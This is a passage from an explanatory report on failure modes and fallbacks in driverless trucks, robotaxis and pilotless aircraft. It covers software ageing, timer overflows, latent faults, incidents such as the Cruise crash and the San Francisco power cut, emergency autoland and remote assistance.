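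Roadworks may appear or change their layout after the truck has left. Highway agencies often close lanes at night to avoid heavy traffic, so a truck that drives overnight may meet more closures than one whose driver stops to sleep. At a closure, as at the construction site that Brettin and colleagues describe, the vehicle may need remote help just as it leaves its operational design domain.

Changing conditions can also expose a defect that was harmless earlier in the day. A small crack in a lens may let in moisture, which condenses when the air cools and scatters the light. A worn lidar scanner may produce irregular gaps that are hard to tell from the effects of fog. Possenti and colleagues warn that ordinary fault detection can miss such combinations because they look like natural variation in the scene. They derived these combinations by reasoning from single faults, so the examples are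 plausible mechanisms, not recorded failures on the road.

### Memory leaks

A program that runs for weeks can slow down or crash even though no physical part has worn out. Engineers call this *software ageing*. Most of the bugs that cause it involve memory, according to *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020). In a typical memory leak, a program reserves memory for a task, fails to release it afterwards, and reserves more the next time.

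If a driving program leaked 10 megabytes of memory an hour, it would lose 40 megabytes in a four-hour test, which developers could easily miss. After 30 days without a restart, it would have lost 7.2 gigabytes, which might be enough to slow or stop it. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) found that applications written by AI language models could pass their functional tests and still be unsuitable for long runs. It also cites earlier experiments that found ageing in object-detection programs, which do a similar job to part of a truck's software.

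The speed of a memory leak can depend on which programs run together. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) measured four configurations of the software that runs large language models. The fastest leak was nearly 100 times the slowest, and the difference came from the combination of the main program and the layer hosting it. Driving software may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test the complete system, rather than only its separate programs, for at least as long as it will run between restarts.

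The usual remedy is a planned restart, which engineers call *rejuvenation*. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) describes ageing in control systems at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, and examines when best to restart them, since a system cannot work while it restarts. Similarly, a truck can restart its main computer safely only when it is parked or when another computer can drive.

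### Counters that overflow

Computers often measure time by counting ticks since they were switched on, but a counter has a maximum value. For a signed 32-bit counter, a common type that can also hold negative numbers, the maximum is 2,147,483,647. The next tick typically turns it into a large negative number, and any program that relies on it may then produce wrong results. A counter that advances every hundredth of a second reaches this limit after about 248.6 days.

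An urgent FAA directive published in May 2015 described a defect in the Boeing 787's generator control units, which manage the electricity from the engines (Federal Register, 2015). A software counter in each unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a "failsafe" mode. If the four main units had been switched on together, they would all enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned that this could lead to loss of control.

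The FAA confirmed the overflow but did not give the counter's size or the length of its tick. The explanation based on hundredths of a second is therefore inferred from the number 248, but it is very likely correct.

Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA required airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, less than half the time the fault took to appear. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required a permanent fix. It took effect that November and gave airlines 12 months to install new software in all six of each aircraft's generator control units, after which they could stop the repeated shutdowns.

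The Airbus A350 had a much shorter limit, and its fault appeared in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017) after some of the aircraft's electronic systems lost contact with its data network. Airbus's analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, or just over six days. Airlines reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a particular function.

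EASA required airlines to switch the A350's power off and on again, on the ground, at intervals of no more than 149 hours. *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1*, effective 26 July 2019, let them stop once they had installed corrected software. Another EASA directive, *AD 2017-0209R1*, describes the same 149-hour fault and refers to an Airbus service bulletin for the A380, so the problem affected more than one type of aircraft.

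The cause is less certain for the A350 than for the 787. EASA refers to resetting an "internal timer" but does not mention an overflow. An unsigned 32-bit counter, which holds no negative numbers and so counts twice as high as a signed one, would overflow after 149.1 hours if it advanced 8,000 times a second. This is suggestive, but a tick rate can be chosen to fit almost any duration.

Driving software can contain similar weaknesses. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reported two possible integer overflows in Autoware, an open-source driving system, whose developers acknowledged and fixed them within a month. The paper did not show that either overflow depended on how long the software had been running.

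Timing errors can also grow gradually. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its clock calculation had grown to about a third of a second, so the battery searched for the missile in the wrong place. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at a time. If the clocks of two sensors on a truck travelling at 65 miles an hour differed by the same amount, their estimates of a parked car's position would differ by about 10 metres.

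In all three cases, the problem depended on how long the machine had been switched on. Parking a truck overnight therefore does not help if its computers stay on, but a restart of a few minutes may be enough.

### Hidden faults in backups

Many safety systems have a backup that does nothing until the main part fails. If the backup fails first, the system still appears to work. Engineers call this a *latent fault*, a failure that stays hidden until somebody tests the failed part or the vehicle needs it.

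The 787 had a fault of this kind too. Its data network carries airspeed, altitude and engine readings, and a monitoring function rejects messages that are too old. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) followed a report that this function could be lost after 51 days of continuous power. Losing it would not by itself corrupt the readings, but if a network switch then failed, the pilots' displays could present false or outdated readings as valid, possibly without warning. The FAA again required airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals. The fault does not quite fit the most likely simple explanation, an overflow in an unsigned 32-bit counter of milliseconds, because that would happen after 49.7 days rather than 51.

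### What a regular check is worth

A calculation shows how much checking for hidden faults helps. Suppose a truck has a main steering computer and a backup, each failing at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The system detects a failure of the main computer at once, but a failure of the backup stays hidden until the next check, done every *T* hours.

At a time *t* after the last check, the chance that the backup has already failed is about *rt*. The chance that the main computer fails in the next small interval, *dt*, is *r dt*. The chance that this leaves the truck with neither is therefore *r²t dt*. Adding this up from one check to the next gives *r²T²/2*, and dividing by the *T* hours between checks gives an average rate of

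*r²T/2* per hour.

The table uses *r* = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 hours. This is a round number, not a measured rate for any truck. The last column applies the result to 200 trucks, each running 20 hours a day. Aurora was aiming for a fleet of that size by the end of 2026.

| Time between checks | Rate at which both are lost | Across 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | About once in 14 years |
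| 100 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | About once in 16 months |
| 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | About 7 times a year |

Checking 100 times as often makes the double failure 100 times rarer, even if the parts are no more reliable. A check every 15 hours gives a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, only slightly worse than a check every 10 hours. A non-stop run to Phoenix therefore adds little to this risk if someone tests the backup before each departure, but the risk becomes dangerous when dozens of trips go by without a test.

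The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The two computers fail independently and at constant rates, so neither is wearing out.
- Each check finds every fault, and technicians repair what they find before the truck leaves.
- *rT* is small. At 1,000 hours it is 0.1, and the formula overstates the exact answer by about 3%.
- The truck stops soon after its main computer fails. If it needs six minutes, the chance of the backup failing during the stop adds only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If it carries on for hours, the addition is much larger.

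Continuous self-testing shortens *T* to minutes or seconds, but only for faults the test can find. A computer can confirm that a backup brake controller has power and responds to messages, but it is harder to confirm, without braking hard, that the backup will stop a fully loaded truck.

Suppose the self-test finds 90% of the backup's failures almost immediately, and the other 10% stay hidden until a full inspection every 1,000 hours. The rate of double failure is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Running the self-test more often would barely change this, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults it cannot find. A self-test that found 99% of failures would lower the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same as a full inspection every 10 hours. A developer who wants to replace inspections with self-tests therefore has to show what share of faults the tests find and how often they raise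 false alarms.

### Faults that strike many machines at once

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that failures are independent. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several parts or vehicles at the same time. The 787 had four main generator control units so that losing any one of them would not endanger the aircraft. But all four ran the same software and could start counting at the same moment, so the same defect could send them into failsafe mode and shut them down together. That response may have been sensible for a single unit, but it was dangerous when all four did it at once.

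Even a small amount of common-cause failure can outweigh the benefit of frequent checks. If 1% of the failures in the steering example disable both computers at once, they add 10⁻⁶ double failures per hour. That is 20 times the rate from independent failures with a check every 10 hours, and checking every hour would not reduce these shared failures. The designer would have to reduce what the two computers have in common, for example by using different software or separate power supplies.

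The same reasoning applies across a fleet. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous lapse on a given night, an average of one will lapse each night, and the chance of ten or more lapsing on the same night is about one in ten million. If 1,000 driverless trucks share a software defect, with a one-in-1,000 chance each night that something triggers it in all of them, the average is also one failure a night, but every truck fails together about one night in three years and none fail on the other nights.

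A software defect can be present in every vehicle in a fleet from the moment an update arrives, whereas one driver's lapse does not normally cause another's. This difference is a matter of degree. Many human drivers are tired at 4 a.m., and a snowstorm affects everyone on the same road, while the trucks in a fleet are in different places and may run different versions of the software. But because vehicles can share a defect, a good average safety record may reveal little about the risk of a rare failure across the whole fleet.

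Such a failure also puts more strain on the people who have to respond. A company might easily recover one stopped truck, but not hundreds in the same hour. But shared software also lets a developer correct a defect in every vehicle once somebody has found it, whereas one human driver's near miss does little to improve other drivers.

Operators can reduce the risk by sending an update to a few vehicles first and by restarting vehicles at different times. If a company restarts all its trucks after the same update, any counters in them will run in step, as they could in the 787's generator control units. Staggering does not help when the cause lies outside the vehicles. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

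## What a vehicle or aircraft does when no person can take over

Driverless vehicles generally stop when they cannot continue, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. An aircraft, however, must keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

On the road, a vehicle is meant to end in a stable stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, as *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out. The UN's new regulation on automated driving, No. 185, uses a more modest term. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records the regulation's adoption in June 2026, and its entry from May shows the drafters replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

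### From the fault to the tow truck

Suppose the main computer fails on a driverless truck travelling at 65 miles an hour on a motorway. The system first has to detect the failure and determine what still works. A computer that stops sending messages is easy to notice, but a weak brake may become apparent only when the truck slows less than it should. Developers also have to decide how much evidence justifies a stop. A truck that stopped at every alarm would make very little progress if its false alarm rate were like that of Tahiraj and colleagues' alignment check.

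The system then has to choose between continuing to an exit or depot, pulling over onto the shoulder, and stopping in its lane. Continuing can be the safest choice. If a truck slows to 50 miles an hour and the next exit is five miles away, it needs six minutes to get there. If its backup computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing the backup on the way is about one in 100,000. The truck should drive on if another driver is more likely than that to run into it when it is stopped in the lane, and the two crashes would be about equally bad.

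The answer changes if whatever broke the main computer is also damaging the backup. If overheating had raised the backup's failure rate to one an hour, the chance of losing it before the exit would be about one in ten, and the truck should stop much sooner. The system must therefore identify, at least roughly, the cause of a fault as well as its effect.

Next, the truck has to carry out the manoeuvre with the hardware that still works. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 210 metres and 15 seconds to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared cuts this to about 85 metres and 6 seconds but gives drivers behind less time to react. Some of the researchers on the Brettin and colleagues paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe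 under their assumptions, and they argue that braking without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even when it ends well.

J3016 allows an ADS to stop the vehicle in its lane as a minimal risk condition. If the failure has disabled the ADS, a simpler function may brake the vehicle in its path, but J3016 classifies this separately as *failure mitigation*. A truck stopped in its lane may therefore fall into either category, though the hazard to drivers approaching from behind is the same.

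Once stopped, the truck has to switch on its hazard lights and alert its operator. Nobody is on board to set out the warning triangles that US law requires of a truck driver. Someone then has to clear the fault remotely, send a technician to drive the truck away, or have it towed. Other drivers can run into the truck until it is moved, so a slower recovery adds to the risk.

### Functions that must survive the fault

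A fault can also disable the systems a vehicle needs to stop, so some functions must be *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep working after a fault at least until the vehicle reaches a safe end state. Engineers already used the term for systems that land airliners automatically in thick fog. Close to the ground, the pilots may have no time to take over safely, so the system has to complete the landing even if one of its channels fails.

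A *fail-safe* system, by contrast, may stop working as long as it ends in a safe state. In a heavy truck's parking brakes, for example, air pressure holds back strong springs, and if the air leaks away, the springs apply the brakes. The truck stops, but possibly in the middle lane. Brettin and colleagues also call a system *fail-degraded* if it keeps working safely but below its normal performance, as when a truck with a failed long-range sensor continues at a lower speed.

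| Function | Why the manoeuvre depends on it | Typical backup |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | The vehicle has to slow at a controlled rate and then stay still | A second brake controller |
| Steering | Even a stop in the lane needs steering on a bend | A second steering motor and controller |
| Electrical power | All the other functions need it | A second supply, isolated from the first |
| Computing | A program has to choose a path and follow it | A second computer, often with simpler software for stopping |
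| Sensing | The system has to find a clear shoulder and avoid people | Overlapping sensors that feed different computers |

The table leaves out the data connection because the vehicle must be able to stop without it.

Where a vehicle stops after a fault determines how long its backup systems must last. Stopping in the lane takes seconds. If the nearest exit is 10 miles away and the truck has slowed to 45 miles an hour, the backup power and steering must last more than 13 minutes. A developer that promises its trucks will leave the motorway after a fault needs longer-lasting backups than one whose trucks stop on the shoulder.

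### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk at about 22 miles an hour and propelled her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi had barely begun to brake when it hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. It ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

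Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, took these figures from reports that Cruise had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the crash, confirms and explains the sequence. After a collision, the software could either pull the car over or keep it still, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

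A map error contributed. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the system did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Because the car was already there, the manoeuvre that injured the woman further could have achieved almost nothing.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a second computer or brake controller would have made no difference. The system selected the wrong version of a collision response its designers had prepared. The dragging ended when a check on the car's own movement detected one front wheel spinning abnormally and the system slowed the car to a stop. Without this check, the car might have carried on for up to 100 feet.

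Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. Koopman concludes that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote advice before it moves again. In this case the wait would have lasted only seconds, which supports his conclusion. He had to rely on partly redacted reports that Cruise had paid for, but the company had no reason to exaggerate facts that counted against it.

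Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same circumstances. The US road safety regulator warned in its acknowledgement of the recall that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash (NHTSA, 2023).

Cruise estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's in late 2026, would cover about 220 million miles a year if each car drove 150 miles a day. If those cars had the same flaw, it could cause between 2 and 22 such collisions a year.

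### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

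ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. SFCTA's figure more likely counts stops than cars, because Bloomberg later estimated Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,200 cars, and one car could stall several times.

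According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Workers had to move more than 60 cars by hand. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted from pictures of the scene that some stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Freeing one car might therefore mean moving another first, which is hard to arrange if the system treats each car separately.

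These cars had not suffered a fault, and a car that pauses for advice at a dark junction has not really begun a fallback. Each pause was probably a sensible precaution on its own. The harm came from how many cars paused at once and how long they waited, and a test of one car at one junction would not reveal either problem.

Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests, but it does not address other events that could stop many cars at once. KQED reported that the city's mayor called for tighter state rules after another traffic breakdown involving Waymo's cars on 4 July 2026.

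### The ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar in central Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. In April, a commander of the local emergency medical service told city councillors that a Waymo car had stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call and blocked an ambulance. The Austin Chronicle reports that the ambulance took another route and that, according to city officials, this blockage did not affect patient care. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quotes an earlier statement by the service that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance".

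According to Waymo's account, quoted in Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*, the car was on its way to collect a passenger when it detected a road blockage and began a U-turn. The ambulance appeared when the car was halfway round, so the car "briefly yielded". Fox News adds that a police officer got in and drove it into a nearby garage. If Waymo is right, the car stopped across the street to give way, not because it had broken down. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well fallbacks work, though it is good evidence that a stationary car can obstruct an ambulance.

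A second blockage that night received less attention but may be more worrying. Four or five Waymo cars blocked a junction on a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances, and ambulances backed up behind them. Police and firefighters signalled to the cars by hand for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic lights. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. The officials' assurance about patient care concerned the first blockage, on Nueces Street.

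Austin expects driverless car companies to set up a digital boundary, called a *geofence*, that keeps their vehicles about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. That night the geofence appeared late and was much smaller.

### Whether stopping is safe

Cruise's car caused further harm by moving after it had stopped, so a rule of always clearing the lane would have failed in that crash. A rule of always staying put would have worsened the incidents in San Francisco and Austin, where stationary cars caused the trouble.

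In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that a stop can lower the risk to the vehicle while passing the problem on to other people. They list 11 incidents from news reports, city documents and a legislative hearing, and sort them by whether the vehicle's perception, planning or control fell short. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time on narrow San Francisco streets. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

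The list's 11 entries are fairly mixed. Five come from a single California hearing in April 2024, one concerns a food delivery robot, and another concerns a car that police pulled over for driving at night without headlights. The paper also attributes the harm in the Cruise crash to a sudden stop, although the dragging began when the car moved again.

Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently. They still hoped to make it representative, but that is hard with public reports because a car that stops without bothering anyone rarely makes the news. The survey is useful as a catalogue of ways a stop can go wrong, but it cannot measure how often that happens.

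Official counts are larger, but they also cannot give a failure rate without the number of miles driven and the number of stops that caused no trouble. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported almost 600 unexpected stops since driverless service began, which the city thought was probably a fraction of the true number. The fire department had also logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. Austin's public dashboard has recorded 248 incidents of all kinds since 2023, but the city does not verify them independently.

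Better reporting rules could supply the missing figures, but a rule can still leave out unsafe stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 comment on the draft UN regulation, noted that the text required companies to report a failure to reach a minimal risk condition but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a truck that made a controlled stop on a blind bend would count as a success.

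Even so, stopping is the right response to most serious faults. A vehicle's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a truck that slows from 65 to 25 miles an hour loses about 85% of that energy, and a stopped truck cannot run into anyone. Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash. If a car can no longer detect the road, stopping is almost always better than driving on, even if it blocks the street.

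However, the other vehicles on the road are still moving. A car that hits a stopped truck at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as one travelling at 25. The case for stopping is therefore strongest on slow city streets, where the main harm is delay, although delaying an ambulance can be deadly. It is weaker on a motorway without a usable shoulder, where a driverless truck would most need a safer place to stop. The three incidents all happened in cities, so they provide little guidance on how driverless trucks would fare.

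### How to make a stop safer

Developers can prepare a car to stop in a better place if something goes wrong. They can mark fire station entrances, railway crossings and narrow ramps on its map as places to avoid, and program it to stay out of a junction until it has room to leave on the far side. But a map made in advance will not show a temporary hazard. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, reversed over a hose and stayed stuck there after the hose had filled with water.

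After a collision, protecting people near the car takes priority over clearing the road. Koopman wants the system to locate every pedestrian, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, before it moves. If it cannot, it should stay still and call for help. An exception seems necessary for cars that stop on a railway crossing or beside a fire, where waiting could be more dangerous than moving.

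Cars could also learn to follow directions from police officers and firefighters. Tandon and colleagues describe a program that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds per decision. The tests used controlled conditions and a standard set of gestures, but a real emergency may involve smoke, darkness and several people waving at once. Tandon and colleagues also cite an independent review that found some commercial robotaxis can respond to traffic police. In Austin, however, a police lieutenant testified that the cars followed traffic lights more reliably than they followed officers' directions.

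The car must also judge whether the person gesturing has authority, because if it obeyed everyone who waved, any passer-by could stop or misdirect it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the system should estimate both what the gesture means and how likely the person is to have authority, then use both estimates to plan a path. That is sensible, though it makes the task harder than the 97% figure suggests.

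Remote help can cover some of what the software misses, and it got the cars moving in Austin, but it works only if the connection holds and enough staff are free to answer. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. San Francisco's dispatcher, by comparison, spent 53 minutes on hold. Letting responders drive the car away themselves is a useful last resort, but it takes police officers and firefighters away from the emergency.

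### What an aircraft does when it loses its link

A pilotless aircraft relies on a data link that carries the remote pilot's commands to the aircraft and its position and instrument readings back to the pilot. If the link fails, which is called *lost link*, the flight computer keeps flying the aircraft, but nobody can change its course.

The crew therefore loads a plan before take-off. In a typical plan, the aircraft continues on its route for a short time in case the link returns. Its transponder, the radio device that identifies it on radar, switches to a special code (7400 in the US). The aircraft then flies to a holding point where reception should be good, perhaps climbing on the way, and circles for a set period. If the link is still down, it flies to a chosen airfield and lands, or goes to a place where a crash would do little harm. Larger aircraft may have different diversion airfields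 for each part of the route. The Global Hawk carries such plans and can land itself.

Above all, the plan has to be predictable. Air traffic controllers cannot talk to the aircraft, but if they know where it will turn and how long it will circle, they can keep other aircraft away. They can do much the same when a human pilot's radio fails, because aviation rules set out the route and height the pilot should follow.

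The software that takes over when an aircraft loses its control link can have an undetected fault. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software problem kept it from returning to base as programmed, and it flew about 23 miles, entering restricted airspace near Washington. Operators regained control, and it landed safely.

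A lost-link plan also assumes that the rest of the aircraft works. On 25 April 2006, the pilot of a US border patrol Predator B drone moved from one control console to another and accidentally shut off the engine's fuel. Not realising this, he deliberately cut the link, expecting the aircraft to climb to a safe height and circle. Without engine power it could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody on the ground was injured.

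Small drones can end a flight more easily than larger aircraft. Many can return to their launch point or descend where they are, and Zipline's fixed-wing delivery drones can come down by parachute. These methods are similar to a car stopping at the roadside. They suit lightweight aircraft over open ground, but a Cessna Caravan full of freight needs a runway or a similar surface.

### Emergency autoland

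An ordinary autopilot offers limited help when the pilots cannot act. On 14 August 2005, the crew of Helios Airways Flight 522 lost consciousness because the cabin had not pressurised. The autopilot flew the aircraft along its programmed route to Athens, where it circled until the fuel ran out and it crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

*Emergency autoland* systems are designed to prevent this kind of accident. The best-known is Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin. The FAA first approved it in 2020 for the Piper M600, a small turboprop. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also engage by itself if the pilot stops responding.

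The system compares nearby airports by distance, runway length, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It sets the transponder to the emergency code, broadcasts its intentions by radio and shows the passengers what is happening. Then it flies the approach using satellite navigation, lowers the landing gear and flaps, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine. This newer system takes over much more of the crew's work than an airliner's automatic landing, which normally requires pilots to choose the airport and set up the approach.

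According to Garmin, its Autoland system was first used from start to finish in an actual emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Neither pilot was hurt.

The aircraft automatically radioed that its pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly. They left Autoland engaged because they faced mountains, icing and an unexplained pressure failure, and they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The flight showed that Autoland could complete a landing in real traffic and difficult weather, but because the pilots could have stepped in, it did not show what would have happened if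 the system had made a mistake with nobody able to correct it.

One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Garmin's own test flights and the evidence it gave the FAA are much better grounds for confidence.

An emergency autoland system can also fail more often per attempt when it backs up a pilot than when it lands a pilotless aircraft, for the same overall risk, because it is needed less often. Suppose it fails once in 100 attempts. If a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, a landing would fail about once in 100 million hours. If a pilotless aircraft permanently lost its link once in 1,000 hours and had to land itself each time, the same system would fail about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often. These rates are illustrative, but this difference in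 use is why approval for rare emergencies does not extend to routine pilotless flight.

### Emergencies that automatic landing does not cover

Emergency autoland works best when the aircraft is sound but the pilot cannot fly it. It needs working flight controls, electrical power and satellite navigation, which jamming can disrupt. It also needs a suitable runway within reach and relies on controllers to move other aircraft out of the way.

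A single-engined aircraft that loses its engine may not be able to reach an airport, so a system that considers only airports may have nowhere to land it. Garmin sells a separate function, Smart Glide, which steers such an aircraft towards a runway within gliding range, but the pilot still has to land it. An aircraft with two engines can face the same problem. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

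Fire leaves little time and can destroy the equipment that an automatic landing needs. On 3 September 2010, a fire broke out in the cargo of UPS Airlines Flight 6, a Boeing 747 freighter that had left Dubai. The fire damaged the flight controls and filled the cockpit with smoke, and the aircraft crashed less than half an hour after the first warning, killing both pilots. A pilotless freighter would have no crew to lose, but it would still have to come down somewhere, so its designers would have to decide beforehand when it should give up on reaching a runway and which open ground or water it should aim for.

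## Supervision by people at a distance

Designers cannot plan for every situation, so companies that run driverless vehicles and pilotless aircraft employ people who can help from a distance. Some answer queries that a vehicle sends, some can drive it, and some only monitor the fleet. The job determines how quickly the person must respond and what happens if the connection fails.

### Who controls the motion

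J3016 defines *remote assistance* as a distant person giving information or advice to an ADS that has met a situation it cannot manage. The ADS continues to steer, brake and accelerate. In *remote driving*, the distant person does these things in real time. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by how the vehicle's software processes what the person sends. Roughly, the software uses advice in its planning and can reject it, while a steering command goes more or less straight to the wheels.

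*Fleet monitoring* means tracking data such as each vehicle's position, condition and surroundings. Shi and colleagues treat it as a precondition for the other two jobs, because monitoring alone does not move a vehicle. Staff who monitor a fleet may still be able to give a few commands, such as releasing a vehicle to start its trip or ordering it to stop safely.

| | Who controls the motion | Delay it can tolerate | If the connection drops |
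|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet monitoring | The ADS | Seconds or minutes | The vehicle continues or stops by itself, and staff lose sight of it |
| Remote assistance | The ADS, with advice | Seconds, if the vehicle can wait safely and the answer is still true when it arrives | The ADS has to cope alone or stop |
| Remote driving | The distant person | A fraction of a second | Nobody is driving until a system on board stops the vehicle |

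Real operations do not always fit these categories. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora replied that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla said its staff can take control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph.

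Waymo told the senator that it does not use remote driving. But it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a fast lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The tool is hard to distinguish from very slow remote driving, since a person decides when the car moves and in which direction.

Researchers also disagree about the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving. If a person draws a path with a mouse and the car follows it, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) classes this as remote assistance, although the survey it relies on classed it as remote driving.

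### Delay and lost connections

Remote drivers face a delay in both directions, because the picture takes time to reach them and their command takes time to get back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a vehicle travels nearly 9 metres at 65 mph and about 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so remote drivers need a very fast connection or a very slow vehicle.

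People also need time to work out what is happening. Colley and colleagues cite a paper by Cummings and others, who concluded that it is unsafe to expect a remote person to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. That limits remote takeover to vehicles travelling below about 10 mph and those that have already pulled over. Tesla's speed limit is consistent with this advice.

The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures they later gave Markey's staff. May Mobility, Motional and Nuro are smaller US developers of automated vehicles.

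| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor (Michigan) | No | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
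| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |

Markey's office sees a safety risk in these differences and notes that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer from abroad. The risk seems overstated for remote assistance. The extra delay is a tenth of a second each way, while Waymo's letter says advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average to arrive after a request, and the agent must spend most of that time looking and deciding. The greater danger is that the scene changes during those seconds. An agent may approve a path just before a cyclist enters it, so the car has to check the path again before moving, as Waymo and its competitors say their vehicles do.

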